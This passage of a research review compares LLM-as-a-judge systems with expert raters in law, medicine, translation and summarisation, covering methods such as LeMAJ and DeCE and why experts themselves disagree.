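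Still, the difference persists in newer work. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, also found that human reviewers criticised novelty more than models did, while the models' comments were more specific. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers and found that the humans more often criticised organisation, writing and the flow of the argument. The models more often commented on whether a paper gave enough detail to repeat the work. The difference in criticism of writing depends on the model, since Teo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models criticised clarity about as much as humans did.

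Models and experts do share many concerns. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that, on 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026, both often raised problems with experimental evidence, theory, clarity and novelty, though with different emphasis. Human ratings separated the papers chosen for talks from those accepted only as posters, but none of the three models' ratings did. Model reviews were cruder in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024), where models praised the writing of every paper, and human reviewers had questioned about a third of the strengths that models listed for accepted papers.

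The judges' reluctance to criticise novelty probably comes partly from missing knowledge, because a reviewer must know the earlier work to dispute a paper's claim to be new. But GPT-6 Astra matched experts on novelty when its prompt asked for a novelty score, so newer models may be able to assess novelty and still seldom raise it unprompted. The judges' neglect of clarity looks more like a sign that they give it less weight than experts do, since everything needed to judge the writing is on the page.

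### What judges miss and why

In *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o marked answers to questions about Korean fire-safety law as right or wrong by comparing them with official answers. It accepted some generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as that of the ministry responsible.

The table lists five things that judges miss, with the likeliest cause of each.

| What judges miss | Example | Source | Likely cause |
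|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | An answer suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. A psychologist called it harmful, but GPT-4 generally failed to flag such harm. | Szymanski and colleagues | Missing knowledge |
| Omissions | Bielik's ruling had no complete header, no proper identification of the parties and no signatures. The committee gave its construction 1 out of 20 and GPT-4o gave it 15. | Karp and colleagues | Leniency |
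| Missing specifics | GPT-4o accepted an answer that didn't name the ministry responsible. | Chae and colleagues | Leniency |
| Faulty reasoning under fluent prose | GPT-4.1's ruling looked genuine but dealt with a legal problem that the case didn't contain. The committee gave its analysis of the facts 5 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave it 27. | Karp and colleagues | Missing knowledge and leniency |
| Unsuitability for the audience | A psychologist preferred a brief list of symptoms because a long one might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 tended to prefer more detail. | Szymanski and colleagues | Different weights |

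Missing knowledge best explains why judges differ from experts on harmful advice, because defining the fault didn't solve the problem in *CounselBench*. Therapists know when a suggestion such as a breathing exercise is ordinary support and when it is treatment that needs supervision. A one-line definition can't fully convey this knowledge, and a judge without it will flag some harmless answers and pass some harmful ones.

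By contrast, a judge can notice some omissions without special knowledge. GPT-4o overlooked the missing signatures in Bielik's ruling, even though it had been instructed to mark the document's essential elements. Newer judges don't always overlook omissions. GPT-5 was strict about dosing and monitoring, and the Mayo Clinic judge was strict about completeness.

The evidence on missing specifics is the weakest of the five. GPT-4o passed only about 3% of the answers that human raters marked wrong, and it failed 15% of those they marked right, often because an answer gave more detail than the official one. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who were not experts in fire-safety law. They argued that the official answers made expertise unnecessary, and they agreed with each other closely (a kappa of 0.88). The official answers may well have prevented most of the mistakes that GPT-4o would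 otherwise have made about specifics.

How easily a judge spots faulty reasoning probably depends on how much outside knowledge it needs. Teo and colleagues planted 1,164 contradictions in versions of 257 research papers and tested whether automated review systems would report them. The systems caught a larger share of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims than of those in minor details. A reviewer can detect a contradiction by comparing two passages, but must know what a statute covers to see that it has been misapplied. The planted errors may also have been easier to find than real ones, since human raters thought that about a third of a sample of them didn't fit the surrounding text.

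The most plausible explanation for GPT-4o's problem in the Polish exam is that it gave credit for the presence of legal reasoning without checking each step against the correct legal analysis, which it had. A lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o may have been unable to detect that a cited article didn't exist, but it could have used the analysis to detect that a ruling addressed the wrong issue.

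### Whether judges prefer text written by models

A judge might also reward the style of its own model, or of language models in general. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026) collected 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. Each message had one reply from the patient's care team and one from a bot based on GPT-4. Three clinicians scored the replies without knowing who had written them. They preferred the care team's replies on completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's on empathy. Four judges from 2024 or earlier scored the same replies with the same rubric.

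GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all scored the bot's replies higher overall than the care team's, by about 1.9 points out of 20. Hao and colleagues suspect that the models recognise and favour their own kind of writing. But Gemini and Llama come from other companies and favoured the bot as much as GPT-4o did, so a preference for a model's own output can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 would be the best test, but its reported results are contradictory. According to the text, it scored the bot higher, while a figure caption lists the care team as higher, by 19.45 to 17.7.

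The judges may instead have had a different standard for a complete reply. Care teams often deal with the most urgent question and ask the patient to call about the rest, which makes sense in a clinic but looks incomplete in writing. The bot's replies looked fuller but could be generic. In an earlier round of scoring, one clinician complained that the bot had given standard advice for an itchy rash without asking what kind of rash it was.

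Other studies don't show a consistent bias towards a judge's own model. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o scored Claude's ruling two points higher than the ruling by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. Experts also sometimes prefer model-written text. The professionals in *CounselBench* gave Llama 3.3's answers an average of 4.29 out of 5 and the therapists' answers 2.60. So a judge that scores a model's answer above a person's may not be biased, and only a comparison with blinded experts can show whether it is.

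### Whether judges learn the preferences of lay people

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the gap between judges and experts comes from training. Developers train chat models on people's choices between answers, and most of those people are not experts in the subject. A model trained this way may learn to favour what lay people like, and do the same when it judges. GPT-4 agreed more with lay users than with experts, which fits this explanation.

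But GPT-4 could also agree with lay users because it lacks the same knowledge they do. People who don't know the risks of a ketogenic diet can't mark an answer down for ignoring them, so they rely on what they can see, such as how thorough the answer looks. A judge without that knowledge would make similar choices even if it had never learned from lay ratings. The Polish exam counts somewhat against this explanation, since GPT-4o was far too generous even with the correct analysis in its prompt. But that generosity could be a general tendency to give high marks, unrelated to lay taste.

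Lay preferences also can't explain why models sometimes give technical criteria more weight than experts do. GPT-5 was stricter than rheumatologists about treatment guidelines and monitoring, which few lay people would think to check. Models reviewing research papers give more attention than experts do to whether others could repeat the work and less to whether the writing is clear, the opposite of what one would expect from a judge with lay tastes.

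If training on lay choices is part of the cause, training on experts' choices should narrow the gap. GPT-5's more expert-like ranking in *CounselBench* is compatible with this, but GPT-5 differs from the older judges in many other ways. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model on lay people's choices and another on experts', then having both judge answers on which the two groups disagree.

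## The view that judges improve when they follow the experts' steps

Supporters of a third view think developers could close much of the gap by changing a judge's instructions, which they can do even when they can't retrain it on experts' choices. A physician reading the warfarin answer checks each statement about a drug, looks for missing warnings, and only then decides whether the answer is safe. A single-prompt judge can give a score without doing any of this. On this view, the judge often has the information needed to find the fault and would find it if the prompt led it through the expert's checks.

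This view is more plausible for some faults than for others. Steps can supply a missing criterion or correct how much weight the judge gives each one, but a judge that doesn't know how paracetamol affects warfarin will still accept a false sentence about it.

### How LeMAJ copies a lawyer's review

For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) first asked four lawyers how they review another lawyer's work and what they check before accepting it. One compares each sentence of the answer with the matching part of the contract. Another first works out what the answer should contain, so if the contract has five exceptions, all five must appear. A third checks that the answer addresses the question, follows each citation to its source, and then searches the contract for keywords in case the answer missed something. The fourth gave a much longer list, including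 the links between clauses, the client's needs, plain language and formatting.

The team turned these accounts into a procedure that a language model carries out in one prompt. The model splits the answer into single assertions. It tags an assertion "incorrect" if it contains a factual error or an invention, "irrelevant" if it is true but doesn't bear on the question, and "correct" otherwise. It then adds any important point that the answer left out and tags it "missing". LeMAJ has no step for plain language or the client's needs, so it copies only part of what the fourth lawyer described.

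The scores come from counting the tags:

Correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

Recall = correct / (correct + missing)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

LeMAJ uses F1 as the relevance score. In the paper's example, the question is about the payment terms of a service contract. According to the answer, payment follows a schedule in another document, and invoices are due within 45 days unless the order form sets different terms. LeMAJ tags the schedule and the 45 days as correct and the exception for the order form as irrelevant. It also identifies one missing point, that the supplier may suspend the service if the customer pays late. Correctness is therefore 2/2, or 1. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is also 2/3, or about 0.67.

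A single debatable tag can change the result a lot. Many lawyers would surely consider a clause that allows different payment terms relevant to a question about payment terms. If the assertion about that clause counts as correct, precision rises to 1, recall to 3/4 and F1 to 0.86. The formulas also give every point the same weight, so leaving out the supplier's right to suspend the service lowers the score no more than leaving out a minor detail about invoices. Enguehard and colleagues suggest giving recall more weight when omissions matter most, but someone still has to choose the weight.

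### How closely LeMAJ matches lawyers

The team tested LeMAJ on two sets of answers to questions about contracts. The first had about 1,000 question-answer pairs from Robin AI, the legal technology company that developed LeMAJ with Amazon Web Services. The second had 170 answers based on LegalBench, a public benchmark of legal reasoning. Models had made few mistakes on the LegalBench questions, so 20 of the 170 are wrong or partly wrong answers that the team wrote by hand.

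Lawyers scored each answer for correctness and relevance on a five-point scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) was the judge both for LeMAJ and for the baselines from DeepEval, an off-the-shelf evaluation toolkit. None of these judges saw a reference answer, but the older text-similarity measures did. The correlations with the lawyers' scores were as follows, with the best result from each group of baselines:

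| | Relevance, company contracts | Relevance, LegalBench | Correctness, company contracts | Correctness, LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeMAJ | 0.370 | 0.354 | 0.259 | 0.700 |
| DeepEval judges | 0.053 | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.018 |
| Text-similarity measures | 0.174 | 0.248 | 0.164 | 0.203 |

LeMAJ did best in every column, but three of its four correlations are modest. The highest, 0.700, may be partly due to the handwritten mistakes. When nearly every answer is correct, the correlation depends heavily on the few that aren't, and deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot than those a model makes by itself.

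The team also rounded each score down to the nearest quarter and counted exact matches with the lawyers. On this measure, LeMAJ scored 0.35 for relevance on LegalBench and DeepEval scored 0.45. Enguehard and colleagues explain that DeepEval gave nearly every answer an almost perfect score, and that 48.2% of the answers were fully relevant, so DeepEval was often right without telling good answers from bad. This seems fair, and rounding down also lowers LeMAJ's accuracy. An answer with nine correct points and one missing has an F1 of 0.95, which becomes 0.75 even if the lawyer gave full marks. But the same explanation weakens LeMAJ's best results, accuracies of 0.95 and 0.88 for correctness. The team says that more than 90% of answers are typically fully correct, so a judge that gave every answer full marks would have done about as well.

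In another experiment, two lawyers graded the 150 original LegalBench answers both on the five-point scale and by tagging assertions that LeMAJ had already separated. They gave the same correctness score to 77% of answers on the scale and to 88% with the tags. Agreement on relevance was 53% on the scale and 54% with the tags, but the change varied by type of contract, with agreement rising from 55% to 82% for strategic alliances and falling from 47% to 27% for outsourcing.

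The gain on correctness amounts to 17 answers, and some of it may come from the change of scale. If one lawyer calls an answer "completely correct" and the other "mostly correct", they disagree on the five-point scale, but with tags both give it a 1 unless one marks an assertion as false. The flat result for relevance is more informative because it shows that following the same procedure didn't give the lawyers a common standard. They looked at the same assertions and still disagreed about which ones mattered.

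LeMAJ's mistakes also suggest that telling a judge to check every assertion doesn't tell it how much detail is enough. The team examined 212 errors in LeMAJ's tags and attributed 90 of them to leniency about how much detail a point needed. Another 44 were other wrong tags, 41 were assertions that LeMAJ had skipped, and 34 came from splitting the answer differently from the lawyers. Leniency was also a major weakness of GPT-4o in the Polish law exam.

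The procedure also requires a model that can carry it out. In one set, lawyers tagged 24 assertions as incorrect and 857 points as missing. On the same set, Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), a much smaller model, tagged none as incorrect and 445 as missing. One fine-tuned version of Haiku matched the lawyers' tags about 82% of the time but still tagged no assertions as incorrect.

Enguehard and colleagues suggest using LeMAJ to decide which answers lawyers can skip. On LegalBench, LeMAJ gave 51 of 150 answers a score of 1 for correctness and at least 0.85 for relevance, and skipping them would save about 30% of the lawyers' time. The lawyers gave these answers an average correctness score of 0.96. This is weak evidence that LeMAJ can identify answers that are safe to skip, because most of the other answers were correct too.

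### How DeCE turns a reference answer into checks

In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) describe a different approach, DeCE, developed at Thomson Reuters, a publisher of legal information. DeCE draws a separate list of criteria from the reference answer to each question. Attorneys wrote 224 questions about US law and divided each reference answer into required information, such as the governing statute, and helpful information, such as supporting cases. The division reflects how lawyers rank a statute that settles the issue above a case that only illustrates it.

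DeCE uses four prompts. To measure recall, the model turns the required information into yes-or-no criteria and then checks the answer against each one. To measure precision, it lists the elements of the answer and then checks whether the reference answer supports each of them. One example concerns medical malpractice claims in Minnesota, where the plaintiff must serve one expert affidavit with the summons and another within 180 days. The answer met three of four criteria and the reference supported four of its six elements, so recall was 0.75 and precision 0.67. The two combine into an F2 score, which counts recall more heavily:

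F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Here it comes to 0.73.

Legal experts reviewed all 979 criteria that the model had extracted and left 87% of them unchanged. One criterion they corrected had required the answer to cite one of two named cases, and they changed it to also accept any other relevant case that established the same principle. The original criterion would have failed a sound answer for citing a different precedent.

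To test DeCE, four legal experts with at least ten years' experience assessed 100 answers, which came from five models answering 20 questions each. One expert assessed each answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) was the judge in every method that used a language model. DeCE's F2 scores correlated at 0.78 with the experts' F2 scores, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave a single score from 0 to 4. The correlation was 0.42 for G-Eval and 0.48 for GPTScore, which both scored precision and recall from general definitions. It was 0.38 for RAGChecker, which checks individual claims but treats them all as equally important, and about 0.1 for the word-overlap measures.

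DeCE's advantage was almost entirely in recall. On precision, its correlation with the experts was 0.69, the same as GPTScore's and just above G-Eval's 0.66. On recall, the correlation was 0.80 for DeCE, 0.56 for GPTScore and 0.53 for G-Eval, although all three had the reference answer. Judges often fail to notice what an answer leaves out, and DeCE makes omissions easier to spot by giving the judge a list of things to find. The recall result is the best evidence for the view that steps help.

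The experts, however, had also assessed the answers in DeCE's way, criterion by criterion, and their scores went through the same formula. In a separate exercise, experts gave GPT-4o's answers to all 224 questions one overall score each, using the same rubric as the single-score judge. An appendix to the paper gives the correlations for both exercises:

| | Experts scoring part by part | Experts giving one overall score |
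|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Single-score judge | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Each judge agreed better with experts who had used its own method. The two columns cover different answers, so only comparisons within a column are fair. The single-score judge matched the experts' overall scores better, so a developer who wants to predict an expert's overall opinion has no reason, on this evidence, to prefer DeCE. The choice of F2 also favours DeCE somewhat. F2 weights recall more heavily than precision, and the team chose that weighting partly because DeCE's recall had matched the experts better than its precision had. With only one expert per answer, we can't tell whether 0.78 is better or worse than the agreement between two experts.

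### What the two comparisons leave open

The single-score judge in the DeCE study was already following steps. Its prompt told it to analyse the question, study the reference answer and note what was required, compare the two answers, list specific faults such as missing information or the wrong jurisdiction, and weigh them in a grade. It also had graded examples. The study therefore compared two judges with detailed steps, rather than a judge that follows an expert's steps with one that doesn't. One judge made its checks in separate calls and computed the score by formula, while the other used its own judgement of how much each fault counted.

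LeMAJ's baselines have the opposite problem of being too weak. DeepEval's correctness judge got a short prompt that called it a legal expert, listed its inputs and asked it to evaluate the answer's correctness, but didn't define what counts as correct. DeepEval's relevance measure split the answer into parts and still had almost no correlation with the lawyers' judgments, so splitting alone can't explain LeMAJ's lead. That measure compares the answer with the question, whereas LeMAJ also searches the contract for information the answer omitted.

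Correlations near zero are also far below what judges usually achieve. The median in the medical studies that Li and colleagues reviewed was 0.69. Contracts are a different subject, and a set of mostly correct answers gives a judge fewer differences to detect. Even so, a single prompt with clear definitions might have closed much of the gap with LeMAJ.

DeCE depends on a reference answer that only an expert can write. Writing or evaluating one example can take an expert up to an hour, which is reasonable for a benchmark with fixed questions but not for checking replies to new questions every day. The reference answer may also be incomplete, because legal questions often have several valid lines of argument. DeCE will treat a sound authority as unsupported if the attorney didn't list it. In *Thomson*, a report on a Thomson Reuters language model evaluated partly with DeCE, Chen, Parker and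 colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the method is only as trustworthy as its reference answers and the expert judgements used to validate it. As in *PRBench*, experts contribute much of their knowledge before the judge evaluates anything.

### Tests with translators' guidelines

Translation offers a better test, because professional evaluators follow written procedures that researchers can also give to a model. In one widely used scheme, the evaluator marks each error and labels its type and severity. A formula then computes the score, typically with five penalty points for a major error and one for a minor one.

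Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, gave GPT-5.2 (December 2025) several versions of such guidelines. Three professional linguists had marked the errors in two Russian translations of each of 300 English passages. The team measured how well the model found those errors and how often it agreed with the linguists on which translation was better. For comparison, they scored one linguist against the other two in the same way.

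| Instructions | Finding errors (F1) | Picking the better translation |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier short prompt, with examples | 0.270 | 60.7% |
| Brief version of the linguists' guidelines | 0.342 | 59.7% |
| Full definitions, no examples | 0.312 | 58.3% |
| Full definitions with examples | 0.393 | 56.7% |
| A linguist | 0.455 | 75.3% |

The linguists' guidelines clearly helped the model find errors, but the full definitions did worse than the brief version until the team added examples of errors. None of the guidelines helped the model pick the better translation, and with 300 pairs, the small differences on that task could easily be chance.

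A later version used GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and worked examples that several linguists had agreed on. It scored 0.487 for finding errors, slightly above the linguist, but still picked the better translation only 67.0% of the time. A judge can therefore carry out an expert's steps about as well as the expert and still reach a different verdict. One possible reason is that the model finds the right errors but misjudges how serious they are, which also affects the verdict.

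Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, ran a broader test at Apple. They gave four models an adapted version of the human evaluators' guidelines and compared how well the models agreed with the humans to how well the humans agreed with each other. One part of the study covered 44 combinations of language pair and text type. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), the best of the four models, agreed with the humans significantly more than the humans agreed with each other in 8 combinations and significantly less in 20. In another part, the models fell further behind the humans on minor errors than on major ones. On minor errors, two humans who marked the same translation had an F1 score of 0.33 with each other, while the models scored between 0.12 and 0.17 with the humans.

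The models sometimes failed to carry out a step. The guidelines required a score of zero for any translation in the wrong language or variety of a language. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The human evaluators consistently gave these translations a zero, but the models consistently gave them high scores because the meaning was accurate. The rule was in the prompt and required no complicated weighing, so the models either couldn't tell the two varieties apart or didn't apply the rule.

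The study is good evidence that a copy of the experts' instructions isn't enough by itself, but the instructions may still have helped, since Almaghout and colleagues didn't test a simpler prompt. They also switched off extended reasoning for two of the four models and set it low for a third, which may have made the models worse at following a long procedure.

### The conditions of a fair test

A fair test of this view would compare a judge that follows the experts' steps with one that doesn't, giving both the same model, the same information, equally detailed instructions and the same amount of computation. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, comes close. The judges shared the model, the inputs and the level of detail in the prompt, but the amount of computation differed because each judge could write as much as it needed. The result depended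 on what the judge split up. Zhang notes that earlier work with reference answers had not separated the effects of splitting, instruction detail and cost.

Each of these differences could be mistaken for a benefit of the experts' steps. Asking for missing points reminds the judge that completeness matters, and a single-prompt judge might do just as well with the same reminder. A reference answer supplies knowledge that the judge may lack. Extra computation can help whatever the steps are. When Popov and colleagues combined the outputs of three different models, the F1 score for finding errors rose from 0.487 to 0.521 without any closer imitation of experts. DeCE needs four calls for each answer, so it would be fairer to compare it with a single-score judge that reasons at similar length or averages several attempts.

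The experts' verdicts also need to be independent of both methods. In the DeCE study, which judge performed better depended on how the experts scored the answers. In a better design, at least two experts would grade each answer in their usual way before seeing any list of criteria.

Even a test that met all these conditions might show only that steps help, not that they have to be the experts' steps. Finer steps don't always help. In *DEER* (2025), judges' correlation with experts fell when researchers broke the rubric into many small items and recovered when they added expert guidance for each task. Researchers could test whether the experts' procedure matters by writing a second procedure of the same length without consulting experts, then running the same judge with each. If LeMAJ's four steps did no better than four sensible steps from someone who had never reviewed a contract, the interviews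 with lawyers would have added nothing to the judge's accuracy.

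## The view that experts share no single standard

In the LeMAJ study, two lawyers who tagged the same assertions disagreed about which ones were relevant. Supporters of a fourth view think such disagreement is often more than noise around a right answer. Experts in one field may use different criteria or weigh the same criteria differently, so there may be no single set that they all apply, and a judge's agreement with experts depends on which experts the evaluator asks.

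### One judge and two panels

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups of people. The test used SummEval, a 2021 collection of 1,600 summaries, in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the facts in the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B (2024) score the same summaries. The correlations were as follows:

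| | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One expert and the other two | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The judge's scores agree fairly well with the experts' scores, but the same scores barely agree with the crowd's. A stronger judge probably wouldn't agree with the crowd any better. Narayanan ran six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip at 3 billion. Their correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the largest judge did.

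The crowdworkers agreed with each other well, so they weren't answering at random. A panel's reliability is the share of the variation in its average scores that reflects something its members agree on, rather than their individual quirks. It was 0.82 to 0.83 for the crowd and 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts, depending on the criterion. But reliability doesn't show what the members agree on. If five people scored each summary by how interesting the news story was, they would agree closely, but their scores wouldn't show which system writes better summaries.

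The crowd's scores partly fit that pattern. The choice of system explained about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores, no more than chance would produce, but 18–34% of the variation in the experts'. The choice of article explained 11–16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% by chance. Most of what the crowdworkers agreed on was therefore specific to individual summaries, and Narayanan doesn't identify what that was. It wasn't the summary's length, and a tendency to give a summary similar scores on every criterion could explain very little of the gap.

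It is odd that five people could agree about the summaries and yet see no difference between 16 systems. The results would look much the same if the dataset had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the same article. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, and it would have to be in the original data, because SummEval also reports almost no correlation between the panels. But Narayanan's checks wouldn't have caught it, because they compared agreement within each panel with published figures, and a mix-up of this kind wouldn't change that agreement.

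The two panels also followed different procedures. The crowdworkers scored once, without seeing each other's scores, while the experts scored twice and saw their colleagues' first scores before the second round. The experts' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. The study therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of procedure. It also covers only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template, and it doesn't show which panel is right.

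### The most a perfect judge could score

Even within one panel, the experts' inconsistency limits how closely a judge can match them, as with the research ideas in *InsightPro*. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, defines the highest achievable correlation as the one between a perfect predictor and the human ratings. This reliability ceiling is the square root of the panel's reliability:

ceiling = √Rₖ, where Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

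Here R₁ is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. On relevance, a single SummEval expert had a reliability of 0.453. For three experts, the reliability is 3 × 0.453 / (1 + 2 × 0.453), or 0.713, and the ceiling is √0.713, or about 0.84. The judge's correlation of 0.59 is 70% of that ceiling and about the same as one expert's correlation with the other two, so on relevance the judge was roughly as good as an expert but well short of perfect. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses both benchmarks and notes that a model can exceed either by chance in a limited sample.

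Noise can't explain the gap between SummEval's expert and crowd panels. If two noisy sets of scores measure the same thing, their correlation should be about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies this formula to models and human raters. For relevance, the formula predicts a correlation between the two panels of √(0.713 × 0.822), or about 0.77, but the actual correlation was 0.07.

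The ceiling calculation also assumes that each rater's score is one true score plus independent error, which supporters of this view reject. If the experts hold two different standards, their average reflects a mix that none of them uses, and a judge could reach the ceiling by matching that average. SummEval's experts had also seen each other's scores, so their errors weren't independent, and the calculated ceiling is probably too high.

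### Professional translators and crowdworkers

Research on machine translation had already found a similar split. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-evaluated translations from WMT 2020, an annual competition. They collected scores on a scale from 0 to 6 from crowdworkers and from professional translators. A separate group of professionals marked errors for penalty points instead. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, including some by humans. Three examples show how much the rankings differed:

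| | Official competition scores | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase, English to German | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Human translation B, Chinese to English | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| THUNLP system, Chinese to English | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |

The paraphrase was a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as possible. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. But a mix of researchers and translators assigned the official English-to-German scores, so lay preferences alone don't explain why the paraphrase ranked last.

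This study partly fills the gap in Narayanan's. The crowdworkers' ranking differed from that of the professionals who used the same scale, but a second group of professionals, using a different method, produced nearly the same ranking as the first. So who does the rating seems to matter more than how they do it, although the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowdworkers only one. The two groups of professionals agreed mostly on whole systems, and the rank correlation between them on individual segments was only about 0.5.

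### Disagreement within a profession

Experts with similar training can differ much more than these translators did. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 model-written answers to invented messages about mental health. They used a detailed rubric with eight criteria and had practised with it together for 90 minutes. Even so, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly the answer stated the AI's limits) to only 0.30 for active listening.

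In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and thought suggesting professional help was enough to set a boundary. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. C emphasised that a model can't know a user's culture and circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI.

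Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 on boundaries, including 96% of the answers that psychiatrist A gave a 4. Those two scores average to 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion. A judge that gave every answer a 2 without reading it would match C 92% of the time and almost never match A.

With only three psychiatrists, it is hard to tell whether the differences are between schools of thought or just between individuals. The rubric could also probably have prevented the disagreement over boundaries by specifying whether an answer must mention that it comes from an AI. Jafari and colleagues object that further training might produce conformity rather than independent professional judgement. But a hospital that needs a consistent policy may want some conformity, provided it is open about whose standard it has adopted.

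Some disagreement between experts arises because the task leaves out information they need. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) had two human-rights lawyers predict the outcomes of 40 cases at the European Court of Human Rights and highlight the facts behind each prediction. Across 76 pairings of a case with an alleged violation, the average kappa for the highlighted words was 0.24. This measure can understate agreement, because two lawyers who rely on the same event may highlight different amounts of text, and one of these lawyers highlighted 30% more than the other. Kappa was 0.09 for allegations missing from the court's database, which were mostly secondary, and 0.28 for the rest. The lawyers said they had needed to know which allegations were secondary.

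The lawyers also said they may sometimes have chosen the same facts but interpreted them differently. Xu and colleagues report that kappa was higher when the lawyers predicted different outcomes (0.34) than when they predicted the same one (0.23). However, the paper's description of how these cases were coded implies the opposite, so the figures only weakly support this explanation.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports another study of the same court. Four legal experts needed several rounds of discussion, covering 12 decisions, to agree on guidelines for when a passage "supports" a finding that someone's rights were violated. They then assessed passages that two computer programs had selected from other cases. Their agreement with each other, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for one program's passages and 0.53 for the other's.

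In the main test, an expert assessed 30 sets of passages, and of the three judges, Llama 3.1 70B (2024) agreed with the expert most. Its kappa was 0.40 on whether the passages were sufficient to establish a violation, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.71. Because only one expert assessed the sets, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the judge's errors and how much from experts not sharing a standard.

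### When more than one rating is defensible

Two experts can also give different ratings without disagreeing. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater would accept more than one rating because the item lacks context or the criterion is vague. Most studies make the rater choose one anyway, so the data don't show that the rater would have accepted another.

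Suppose 100 people label a comment as toxic or not toxic. Forty would accept only "toxic", 30 would accept only "not toxic", and 30 would accept either. If those last 30 split evenly when they have to choose, "toxic" wins by 55 to 45. If they all give the writer the benefit of the doubt, "not toxic" wins by 60 to 40. A judge that answers "toxic" is counted as right only in the first case, even though people's opinions of the comment are the same in both.

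Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices are not enough to recover raters' full opinions, unless the instructions cover cases where a rater would accept more than one rating, for example with a "maybe" option. They recommend asking people and judges for every rating they would accept. In their test on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) ranked first of eight judges by forced choice, and Mistral Small ranked second from last. When they compared all acceptable ratings, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

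This test used toxicity labels, but the same problem could affect experts. Two physicians might both think that a minor omission could justify either a 3 or a 4, but choose different scores. Their disagreement would lower the panel's reliability even though they shared a standard. Low agreement between experts therefore does not prove that their standards differ.

### Whether experts share a core

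One reply to this view is that experts disagree about marginal matters but share basic criteria, such as factual accuracy and avoiding harm. If so, an evaluator could require a judge to apply the shared criteria and set no standard for the marginal matters.

The evidence that experts share a standard is fairly good for factual accuracy. In SummEval, one expert's reliability was 0.90 for consistency with the article's facts, twice as high as for relevance. In the translation study, Freitag and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of systems from accuracy errors alone as from all errors. The translators who marked Chinese-to-English errors also differed less on accuracy than on fluency. The strictest gave 1.8 times as many penalty points as the most lenient for accuracy, but 3.4 times as many for fluency. In English to German, both ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9.

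Disagreement between experts therefore can't account for a judge's failure to catch factual errors. On consistency, where the experts agreed most, the largest Qwen2.5 judge correlated at only 0.61 with them, while one expert correlated at 0.93 with the other two. On relevance, where the experts agreed least, the judge did about as well as one of them.

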